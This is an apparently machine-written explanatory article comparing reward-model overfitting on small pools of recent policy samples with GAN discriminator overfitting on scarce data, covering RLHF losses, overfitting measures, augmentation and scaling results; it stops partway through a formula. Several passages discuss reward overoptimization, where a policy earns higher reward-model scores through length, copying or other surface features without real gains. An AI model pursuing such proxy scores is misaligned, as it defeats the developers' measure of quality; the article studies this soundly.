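# Reward model overfitting to small pools of recent policy samples

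## What do reward models and GAN discriminators have in common, and when does a reward model learn from only a few recent samples?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the policy changes during training, developers sometimes retrain the reward model on its latest outputs. If this recent pool is small, the reward model may overfit, which means it does well on the training examples but worse on new examples from the same distribution, because it has memorized the outputs in the pool instead of learning what makes a response good.

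A similar problem occurs in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. When there are few real images, the discriminator memorizes them and training breaks down. Researchers have measured this failure closely and have several remedies for it. How far the remedies carry over to reward models depends on how similar reward models are to discriminators. The two have nearly the same loss functions, but their data differ.

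### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Developers then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimize the policy against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

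To produce the comparisons, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The training set held 33,000 prompts. Each pair has a preference label, which records which response was judged better.

The reward model $r_\theta$ then has to predict those labels. The usual assumption, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives under its standard name, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

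$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point about 73 percent, a lead of three points about 95 percent. Fitting the model means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs. Adding ten to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues simply shift them until the human demonstrations average zero.

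In the last step, they use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the policy's expected reward. The reward includes a penalty, $-\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely write.

The same paper describes a case of reward model overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so each response took part in up to $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all of a prompt's comparisons into one batch element. Repeated updates on the same responses caused the overfitting, even though the dataset was not small. The same repetition occurs when a developer runs many updates on a small recent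 pool.

### The GAN game, and discriminators that serve as rewards

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up GAN training as a two-player game. The discriminator's output $D(x)$ is an estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

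$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Early in training, the discriminator classifies the generator's crude samples as fake with near certainty, so the second term, $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, gives the generator almost no gradient. In practice the generator therefore maximizes $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same fixed point but a much stronger gradient early on. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would overfit it, so they alternated single updates of the two networks.

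The kinship with reward models shows once the discriminator is written as $D(x) = \sigma(f(x))$, where $f$ is an unbounded score. Its loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log \sigma(f(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log \sigma(-f(x))].$$

Reward models and GAN discriminators use the same logistic loss and differ mostly in what their labels mean. The Bradley–Terry version of the loss compares two scores for the same prompt, while the GAN version compares each score with zero. But Bradley–Terry training also produces a discriminator if the preferred response in every pair comes from a teacher model and the rejected one comes from the policy. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a discriminator this way.

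Adversarial imitation learning combines the two ideas by using the discriminator's output as the policy's reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* for simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk. They start with a fixed set of expert trajectories (records of states and actions). In each round they sample fresh trajectories from the current policy, update the discriminator to separate these from the expert's, and then update the policy so that the discriminator scores its behaviour as more like the expert's. Their $D$ is high for the policy's behaviour, the reverse of the GAN convention, and the policy minimizes $\log D$. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) follows the GAN convention, with $D$ as the probability that a sample is the expert's and $-\ln(1-D)$ as the reward, which is equivalent to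 Ho and Ermon's objective with the labels swapped.

One remaining difference is that a GAN's generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator, whereas the policy in adversarial imitation gets only a reward (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018). Language models also get only a reward, because text consists of discrete tokens and a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token. An image generator can therefore follow the discriminator's gradient towards a spurious feature, while a policy must happen to produce that feature in its own samples before the reward can reinforce it.

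### Why developers retrain reward models

A reward model is trained on comparisons of responses from a particular version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then changes how the policy writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this drift can leave the scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Changing the policy's size can have a similar effect. Almost all the preference data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) came from models with 52 billion parameters, and the paper notes that responses from smaller models tend to fall outside the reward model's training distribution.

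Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested whether retraining the reward model helps. In their online runs, people kept labeling the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. In the offline runs, people labeled only the original model's outputs. With 60,000 labels each, labelers preferred the online summarizer to the offline one in 64 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit.) On a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and online collection made no difference. The size of the summarization gap is uncertain because human labeling made it too expensive to repeat the runs and measure how much they vary by chance.

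There is also a theoretical estimate of the benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures progress with a gold reward, the score of a trusted evaluator that stands in for true quality. Let $d$ be the distance between the trained and the starting policy (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ). If training covers that distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward is

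$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. According to the paper, the law should fail once the rounds become too short, and simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) show gains levelling off after about three rounds.

The derivation also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, meaning that each new reward model is as good as the last. This is a fair simplification when there are plenty of fresh labels. A reward model trained on only a handful of recent outputs would presumably have worse coefficients, which the formula doesn't account for.

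### Three ways to retrain, and what runs short in each

To refit a reward model on new preference labels, people or a stronger model must first compare the policy's latest responses. The policy can easily generate more responses, but labels are scarce. In Ziegler and colleagues' largest runs, each refit could draw on at most about 3,200 new labels. Each time, they reinitialized the reward model and trained it for one pass over all the labels collected so far, not just the new ones. Similarly, most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from the supervised starting models, and only some used responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

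The labels are noisy as well as few, so a reward model that memorizes a small labelled pool also memorizes its labelling errors. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time and with their hired labelers 46 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

A source label records only where a response came from, such as "human" or "policy", so it requires no extra labeling work. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model as a discriminator on expert demonstrations and policy outputs, with half of the data fresh in each round. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) similarly refits its discriminator against recent completions. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) pairs the one human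 answer available for each prompt with one randomly chosen policy answer, and uses only policy answers that have passed an automatic correctness check. This filter keeps the discriminator from merely learning to spot wrong answers, but it also shrinks the pool of policy samples.

Here, samples from the current policy are scarce. A developer could generate more, but this takes computing time, and each batch becomes outdated once the policy changes. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, keeps the latest four batches of the student's behaviour "to reduce overfitting to one batch". Human demonstrations can be scarce too. Zhang and colleagues used only 150 or 570 in their instruction-following experiments, few enough that their discriminator might have memorized either the demonstrations or the policy's samples.

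Some methods adapt the reward model without new labels, using only what the training run already produces. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores for them as feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) and trains a small added component in every round, not the whole network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the drift in the policy's responses as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct judgement of each input stays the same, and corrects the reward model's fit for that shift.

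Responses are plentiful in this setting, but independent evidence about their quality is missing. The danger is clearest in one of the baselines in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, which takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and trains the reward model as if a labeler had preferred the higher-scoring one. If the reward model already overrates long answers, training on these pairs will tend to strengthen that error.

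A GAN trained on little data is short of real images. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement for high-quality image generation at 100,000 to a million real images. The generator makes new images for every batch, so generated images are unlimited and the discriminator overfits to the real ones. A reward model trained on source labels with a small pool of recent policy samples can instead memorize those samples, which are its negative class.

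Memorization should cause different errors in the two models. A discriminator that has memorized its real images will tend to reject real images it has not seen. A reward model that has memorized the policy's recent outputs may fail to penalize the same policy's next output, and so reward it for being new. The analogy is even looser with preference labels, because both responses in a pair can come from the policy, and the reward model would be memorizing which one was preferred.

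### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting and overoptimization both describe a reward model whose scores have become unreliable, and the two are easy to confuse. Lambert defines both in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. In overfitting, accuracy rises on the training examples and falls on held-out examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy earns higher scores while true quality stops rising or declines, even if the reward model does well on its validation set. Lambert calls overoptimization a problem of measurement, not generalization.

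A test for overfitting compares the reward model's accuracy on the recent pool with its accuracy on new responses from the same version of the policy that filled the pool. Responses from a later version would confuse the test, because drift alone could lower accuracy on them. A test for overoptimization tracks a gold reward or human ratings while the policy trains. A reward model could pass the overfitting test perfectly and still lead to overoptimization if its labelers consistently overrated confident-sounding answers.

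Still, overfitting and overoptimization are less separate than Lambert's definitions suggest, because overfitting can cause overoptimization. The same lecture lists three sources of error behind overoptimization, taken from a 2023 talk by John Schulman: the reward model cannot represent the preferences exactly (approximation), it overfits its training set (estimation), or the policy trains too hard against it (optimization). A falling gold reward does not show which of these errors is responsible, and the remedy depends on the cause. More fresh samples would reduce the estimation error but might not reduce the other two.

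### What a scorer can learn from its examples

A reward model or discriminator can lower its loss by learning any feature that separates the two classes in its training data. There are three kinds of such features.

Some differences between samples reflect quality. For example, a summary that gets an article's names right is better than one that swaps them, a mistake Ziegler and colleagues often found in their supervised models.

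Others are systematic surface features, which differ between the classes however many samples one draws but do not themselves make a sample better. Length is the standard example, and Lambert calls it the surface feature that RLHF rewards most. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call the general pattern spurious correlation, where behaviour earns reward because it usually accompanies the true objective, though it has no value of its own.

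Preference labels do not prevent this. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries by wide margins, probably in part because checking for copying is a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more accurate, but the researchers had wanted the labels to measure something else.

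Source labels leave even more room for a discriminator to rely on surface features, because they contain no judgement of quality. Even with unlimited data, the best possible discriminator reflects only how probable a response is under each source. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, against the short reference answers in a question-answering dataset, it learned to write short answers but not to pick out the right words. Its sentences also made less sense than the original model's.

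The last kind is the sample coincidence, a feature that separates the classes in the pool by luck and would not do so in a larger sample. Suppose the word "however" appears in 5 percent of both human and policy responses. The probability that it is missing from a pool of 20 policy outputs is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. If it is missing and there are many human references, some of them will contain it, and every training response with "however" will be human-written. Among 1,000 features this common, about 360 on average will be missing from a pool of 20, and a flexible network can use any of them to identify human responses. With 200 outputs, the expected number falls to about 0.04. But if the policy's answers are longer than the human ones on average, that difference will remain in the larger pool.

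## What goes wrong when a GAN discriminator has too little data?

When a GAN has too few training images, its output improves for a while and then gets worse. This happens because the discriminator memorizes the real images, and its feedback becomes less and less useful to the generator. Karras and colleagues studied this by training the same GAN on smaller and smaller subsets of a large image dataset.

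### Image quality improves, then declines

The GAN was StyleGAN2, an image generator, and the main dataset was FFHQ, which holds 70,000 photographs of faces. Karras and colleagues used a new random subset of the photographs and new random starting weights for each run. They also tried another GAN, BigGAN, but about half of its runs failed to converge, while repeated StyleGAN2 runs gave nearly identical results.

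They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained image classifier first turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its content. If these lists have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $C_r$ for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $C_g$ for the generated ones, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

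A lower score is better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match exactly. Karras and colleagues always compared 50,000 generated images with all the available real images, even when the GAN had trained on only a few of them. A generator that copied a small training subset would therefore not get a perfect score.

In every run, FID fell at first, then stopped improving and started to rise. This happened sooner in runs with smaller training sets.

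*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that StyleGAN2's FID worsened from 6.16 with 30,000 faces to 14.75 with 10,000, 26.60 with 5,000 and 62.16 with 1,000. These are the best scores from each run, so they leave out the later decline in image quality.

How many images are too few depends on how varied they are. Zhao and colleagues also trained BigGAN on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. FID was 7.62 with all the data, 9.64 with half and 25.37 with a quarter, and the run with a quarter of the data collapsed early. A quarter of ImageNet is still around 300,000 images, ten times as many as the 30,000 faces on which StyleGAN2 trained well, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ. Variety presumably matters for a pool of policy outputs too, so a thousand answers to one kind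 of question may cover the range of such answers better than ten thousand answers to every kind of question cover theirs.

### The discriminator's scores drift apart

Karras and colleagues also recorded the discriminator's raw scores ($f$ above), which are positive for images classified as real and negative for images classified as generated. The scores of real and generated images overlapped early in training, then moved steadily apart. FID began to rise at about the time when too little overlap remained.

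This separation does not prove overfitting, since a discriminator that had learned to spot genuine flaws in the generated images would separate them too. Real images that Karras and colleagues held out of training provide stronger evidence. The discriminator's accuracy on these images fell, and their scores came to resemble those of generated images. A discriminator that had learned what real faces look like in general would have scored the unseen faces like the ones in its training set, so this one had largely learned which faces it had seen before.

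Other groups have found the same pattern. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Deceive D*, trained StyleGAN2 on all 70,000 FFHQ faces and on a subset of 7,000. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first in both runs but diverged much faster in the smaller one. Late in that run, the discriminator classified all its inputs correctly with high confidence, while FID got worse.

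Zhao and colleagues also saw this overfitting in BigGAN when they trained it on 10 or 20 percent of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures of animals and objects. The discriminator's accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on its training images and fell below 30 percent on held-out ones. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the discriminator was systematically classifying unseen real images as fake. Even with all of CIFAR-10, the gap between training and held-out accuracy kept growing.

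### Two measures of overfitting

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two numbers. Let $\bar f_{\text{train}}$, $\bar f_{\text{held}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{gen}}$ be the discriminator's average raw scores for training images, held-out real images and generated images. Each average covers four consecutive batches, or 256 images. The first measure is

$$r_v = \frac{\bar f_{\text{train}} - \bar f_{\text{held}}}{\bar f_{\text{train}} - \bar f_{\text{gen}}}.$$

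Suppose the average score is 2.0 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −1.0 for generated images. Then

$$r_v = \frac{2.0 - 0.5}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.5}{3.0} = 0.5.$$

The discriminator scores held-out real images halfway between training images and generated ones. A value of 0 would mean that it scores held-out images as highly as training images, and a value of 1 that it scores them no higher than generated images.

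Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves $r_v$ unchanged, so it suits reward models trained on preference labels, whose scores have no natural zero. However, it needs held-out data, which are hard to spare when there are few examples.

The second measure avoids that cost:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{train}}[\operatorname{sign} f(x)].$$

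Each training image counts as $+1$ if its score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. If a fraction $p$ of the scores are positive, $r_t$ equals $2p - 1$, so it is 0 when half of them are positive, 0.6 when 80 percent are, and 1 when all are. Because $r_t$ depends on how many images score above zero, not how far above, the averages in the example above do not determine it. Karras and colleagues use $r_t$ to set the strength of adaptive augmentation, their remedy for overfitting, which randomly distorts the images shown to the discriminator.

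$r_t$ is only an indirect sign of memorization. If the generator is still poor, a discriminator that generalizes perfectly can also give nearly every training image a positive score. The measure works in StyleGAN2 partly because the scores of real and generated images spread out symmetrically around zero. A reward model trained on preference labels has no such zero point. The closest equivalent would be the sign of the score difference within each training pair, which is training accuracy on another scale. High training accuracy may only mean that the model has learned well.

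Jiang and colleagues define a version of $r_t$ that counts how many generated images score below zero, and a third measure that averages this version with $r_t$. A GAN generates new images for every batch, so a high value on those images reflects the discriminator's confidence rather than its memory of particular images. Only $r_v$ directly compares examples the discriminator has trained on with examples it has not.

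### Why memorization harms the generator

A GAN's generator never receives real images and learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel of a generated image would raise or lower the score the discriminator gives it.

Karras and colleagues plotted the size of these gradients during training. When the discriminator overfit, the gradients became "very simplistic", which the researchers took to mean that the score had come to depend on only a few features. The generator could then produce images that got those features right but otherwise made no sense. For example, if the score depended only on the background colour and the position of the eyes, the gradient would contain no information about a misshapen ear, so training would not correct it.

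The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for overfitting itself. Karras and colleagues show example pictures of the gradients but do not count the features that affect the score. Still, the pictures fit the changes in FID. The gradients stayed much more detailed with adaptive augmentation, which largely keeps FID from getting worse.

The trouble lies in the direction of the gradient and not in its strength. With the loss that StyleGAN2 uses, the generator's update for an image with score $f$ is proportional to

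$$\sigma(-f)\,\nabla f,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. If the discriminator confidently rejects the image with a score of −5, then $\sigma(5) \approx 0.993$, and the loss passes the gradient on at almost full strength. The generator therefore keeps changing, but no longer in ways that reliably make its images more realistic.

The effect is reversed for the real images in the discriminator's own training. A memorized real image with a score of 5 has a weight of $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$, so it contributes almost nothing to further learning. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN, suggests that this could make training unstable. As the signal from real images fades, the remaining updates push the discriminator's scores down until it suddenly misclassifies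 many real images, which causes a large correction.

That would explain the spikes in the discriminator's weights. BigGAN uses a hinge loss, which ignores any example that the discriminator classifies correctly by more than a set margin. Brock and colleagues widened the margin so that more real images would continue to contribute to the loss, but the spikes remained and training still collapsed.

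### Smaller discriminators, stronger penalties and pretraining

Shrinking the discriminator reduces its capacity to memorize, but it didn't prevent overfitting when Karras and colleagues varied the number of feature maps in every layer. Smaller discriminators also generally led to worse images.

Zhao and colleagues had somewhat more success when they trained BigGAN on 10 percent of CIFAR-10 and repeatedly halved the number of channels in both the generator and the discriminator. FID improved from about 40 at full size to 29.02 at a quarter of the width. The results of the two studies may differ because Zhao and colleagues shrank both networks instead of only the discriminator, but the studies also used different models and images. BigGAN's FID with all of CIFAR-10 was 9.59, so shrinking the networks recovered only about a third of what it had lost by training on a tenth of the data.

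Penalizing the discriminator for changing its score too sharply around real images also helps only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, again on 10 percent of CIFAR-10, with this penalty 10,000 times stronger than the setting that worked best on the full dataset, and FID improved from 34.05 to 26.87. With the penalty ten times stronger still, the best FID was 29.14, and the images got worse later in training.

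Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so GAN experiments with pretraining are more relevant to them. Karras and colleagues took a GAN trained on one collection of faces and continued its training on small subsets of FFHQ. It quickly reached a reasonable FID, but the FID soon got worse again. Freezing some of the discriminator's layers helped a little but did not stop the decline.

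Pretraining can still greatly improve the best result of a run. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 1,336 faces from the Metropolitan Museum's art collection and reported the kernel inception distance, which is similar to FID but is not biased by small sample sizes. Lower is again better, and they multiply the values by 1,000. StyleGAN2 scored 35.66 when it started from random weights and 3.16 when it started from a model pretrained on FFHQ. Pretraining thus gives the discriminator a much better starting point, but the discriminator can still overfit if training on a small dataset goes on too long.

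### Does a discriminator need to generalize?

Two years earlier, Brock and colleagues had found that BigGAN's discriminator memorized its training data, though this did not especially worry them. After training on ImageNet, the discriminator classified more than 98 percent of the training images as real but only 50 to 55 percent of the validation images, which they describe as "no better than random guessing". None of the regularization methods they tried changed this.

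"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" concluded that its discriminator was memorizing the training set, but argued that this fits the discriminator's role, which is "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal. On this view, the discriminator's accuracy on new images doesn't matter, because it is only used to train the generator.

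Good evidence supports this view. BigGAN reached an FID of 7.4 on ImageNet, when the previous best was 18.65. The generator did not simply copy its training data. Brock and colleagues found that its outputs were visibly different from the closest training images, whether closeness was measured by pixel values or by the features of pretrained classifiers. Measures that should have reduced memorization by the discriminator also made the results worse. Using a smaller discriminator or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) degraded performance. A gradient penalty at its usual strength prevented collapse but lowered the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, by 45 percent.

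However, the figure of 50 to 55 percent is less striking than it sounds. The ImageNet validation set contains only real images, so accepting half of them amounts to guessing only if the discriminator also accepts about half of generated images. Brock and colleagues report that the discriminator's loss approached zero during training, so it must have rejected nearly all generated images. A discriminator that accepts half of unseen real images and almost no generated ones has learned something general about real images.

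Putting acceptance rates into the formula for $r_v$ in place of average scores gives a rough sense of the difference. If the discriminator accepts 98 percent of training images, about 53 percent of held-out images and almost no generated ones, $r_v$ is roughly 0.46. For BigGAN on a small part of CIFAR-10, where held-out accuracy fell below 30 percent, the same calculation gives more than 0.7, assuming that the discriminator there also rejected nearly all generated images. BigGAN's success on ImageNet shows that a GAN can tolerate partial memorization, but not that it can work without any generalization.

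The argument also depends on how often the discriminator is updated. BigGAN's discriminator takes two training steps for every generator step, so it can correct its errors almost as soon as the generator begins to exploit them. In another experiment, Brock and colleagues went back to a point before training collapsed, froze the discriminator and let the generator continue. The generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. When they froze the generator instead, the discriminator stayed stable.

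Reward models often stay fixed while the policy takes many training steps, so they need to generalize more than a GAN discriminator does, at least between rounds of retraining.

Karras and colleagues also have evidence that memorization causes the decline in image quality. When they used adaptive augmentation to prevent the discriminator from overfitting, its scores for real and generated images continued to overlap, and they report that training converged regardless of dataset size. If memorization were harmless, preventing it should not have made such a difference. However, with only 2,000 images, FID began to worsen once the chance of applying each distortion passed about 50 percent.

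The evidence for large datasets is mixed. When Karras and colleagues doubled FFHQ to 140,000 images by adding mirror images, every kind of augmentation they tried made the results worse. But on the full ImageNet dataset, Zhao and colleagues improved BigGAN's FID from 7.62 to 6.80 just by randomly shifting the images shown to the discriminator. Memorization may therefore have slightly worsened results even in the setting that Brock and colleagues studied.

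More data helped BigGAN. Training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on a collection of 292 million images, but tended to collapse on ImageNet without heavy regularization. The argument that a discriminator can memorize its training data and still be useful is most convincing for datasets of around a million images or more. A discriminator that has memorized a million varied photographs can still give the generator a good deal of information about what real images look like, but one that has memorized a thousand can give far less.

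### Small-data GANs today

Training on little data has become much easier since 2020, but the basic problem remains. In *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on three subsets of a celebrity face dataset. They compared training without augmentation, with the adaptive augmentation of Karras and colleagues, and with the fixed augmentation of Zhao and colleagues, which applies the same set of distortions throughout training. The table gives the FID for each combination.

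| Training images | No augmentation | Adaptive augmentation | Fixed augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| 1,127 | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| 19,451 | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |

Augmentation greatly improved the scores on the two smaller subsets, but with 1,127 training images, the generated faces still had noticeable distortions. With 119, the generator also suffered from mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image. Augmentation does not always help. When De Mitri and colleagues trained BigGAN on the 119 faces, fixed augmentation worsened its FID from 278.97 to 390.61.

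De Mitri and colleagues also tested models that receive more information with each image. One of these, SPADE, gets a map marking the hair, mouth, nose and so on. With the same 119 faces and no augmentation, it reached an FID of 79.64. They suggest that, with the map, the network doesn't have to learn the layout of a face. They add that diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, now produce better images than GANs but also need large amounts of data, and even more computing power.

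Newer methods have improved the scores further. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 230 papers and still lists overfitting among the main challenges. In its comparison of GANs trained on 100 photographs of Barack Obama, adaptive augmentation gives an FID of 45.69, while the best method, DANI, reaches 10.08. On 389 pictures of dogs, the scores are 56.83 and 16.81.

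It is hard to tell how much of this progress is real, because FID is unreliable with so few images. Zhao and colleagues, who assembled the Obama set, computed FID against the same 100 photographs they trained on, so a generator that merely copied those photographs would get a nearly perfect score. Zhao and colleagues checked for copying in other ways and found little of it in their own model.

Comparing the output with a larger set of real images helps only partly. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID, against the full dataset, of a hypothetical generator that exactly reproduces its training subset. With 20,000 or more training images, this copying generator would score close to zero, because a subset that large represents the full dataset well. With 2,000 or fewer, error from the small sample dominated the score. With 1,000 faces, StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation matched the copying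 generator's FID, so the metric could not be used to tell them apart.

Results also depend on which examples happen to be in a small dataset. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues adapted a GAN pretrained on human faces to cats three times, using the same method but a different random set of ten cat photographs each time. The FIDs were 90.0, 71.6 and 49.9. A single run on one small sample can therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

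## Does a reward model retrained on few policy samples overfit in the same way?

With only a few preference labels, chance alone gives a reward model plenty of wrong explanations to choose from. Suppose that responses differ on 10,000 incidental yes/no features, such as whether a response contains a semicolon or opens with a question, and that none of these affects quality. In every labelled pair, exactly one response has a given feature, and it is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. The probability that the feature sides with the preferred response in all $n$ pairs is then $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of features that match every label is

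$$10{,}000 \times 2^{-10} \approx 10 \quad \text{for 10 pairs}, \qquad 10{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.01 \quad \text{for 20 pairs}.$$

Ten more labels eliminate nearly all the features that match perfectly by chance. But real labels are noisy, so even true quality won't match all of them. If quality predicts only 70 percent of the labels, it will match about 35 out of 50. An incidental feature matches at least 35 out of 50 with probability 0.0033, so about 33 of the 10,000 features will match the labels at least as well as quality does, and nothing in the pool's labels favors quality over them.

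A network can also combine many weak coincidences. Add one feature that marks quality and always agrees with the labels, and take a linear scorer that starts from zero and makes a single gradient step. The quality feature gets a weight proportional to $n$, and each incidental feature gets a random weight of about $\sqrt{n}$ in size. On a new pair, the $d$ incidental features together add noise of about $\sqrt{dn}$, so the scorer ranks the pair correctly with probability

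$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{dn}}\right) = \Phi\big(\sqrt{n/d}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 incidental features, this is 53 percent after 50 pairs, 67 percent after 2,000 and 84 percent after 10,000. On its 50 training pairs, however, the same scorer is almost certain to get everything right, since each of those pairs helped to set the weights that now judge it.

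These figures depend on several assumptions, and the number 10,000 is arbitrary. Real features are not independent, since a long response also tends to have more commas, paragraphs and caveats. In many pairs, both responses will have a feature or neither will. A rare feature that separates only five of the 50 pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the label all five times, so rare features produce many coincidences that each explain only a few labels.

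The least realistic assumption is that all the features are equally easy to learn. A pretrained network represents some properties of a text much more strongly than others, and training picks up the strong ones first. If the quality feature has five times the amplitude of each incidental one, its effect on the score is 25 times as large, and accuracy after 50 pairs rises from 53 to 96 percent. Pretraining can therefore help keep a reward model from fitting coincidences in the sample. But it gives the same advantage to any property the network represents strongly, even one unrelated to quality.

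### How much data does a reward model need?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested small datasets directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the gold reward and always labelled the higher-scoring response in a pair as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought little gold reward.

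In this failure, the reward models learned very little, and they don't appear to have memorized their training pairs. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons. After four passes it was 0.684, and the gold reward did not change. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes over 2,000, lowered the loss to 0.655. A model that had memorized its 2,000 pairs would have made confident mistakes on new ones, and its held-out loss would probably have risen above 0.693.

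Four passes may have been too few to cause memorization, and the threshold may not be general. Larger reward models needed about as much data as smaller ones to pass it. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold could be an artifact of their setup.

More recent models show no sign of such a threshold. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each trained model then selected the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates for a prompt. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average gold reward. This maximum grew smoothly with the number of comparisons $M$, following the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the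 smallest reward model, the curve explained 99 percent of the variation.

They also derived a limit on how much any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

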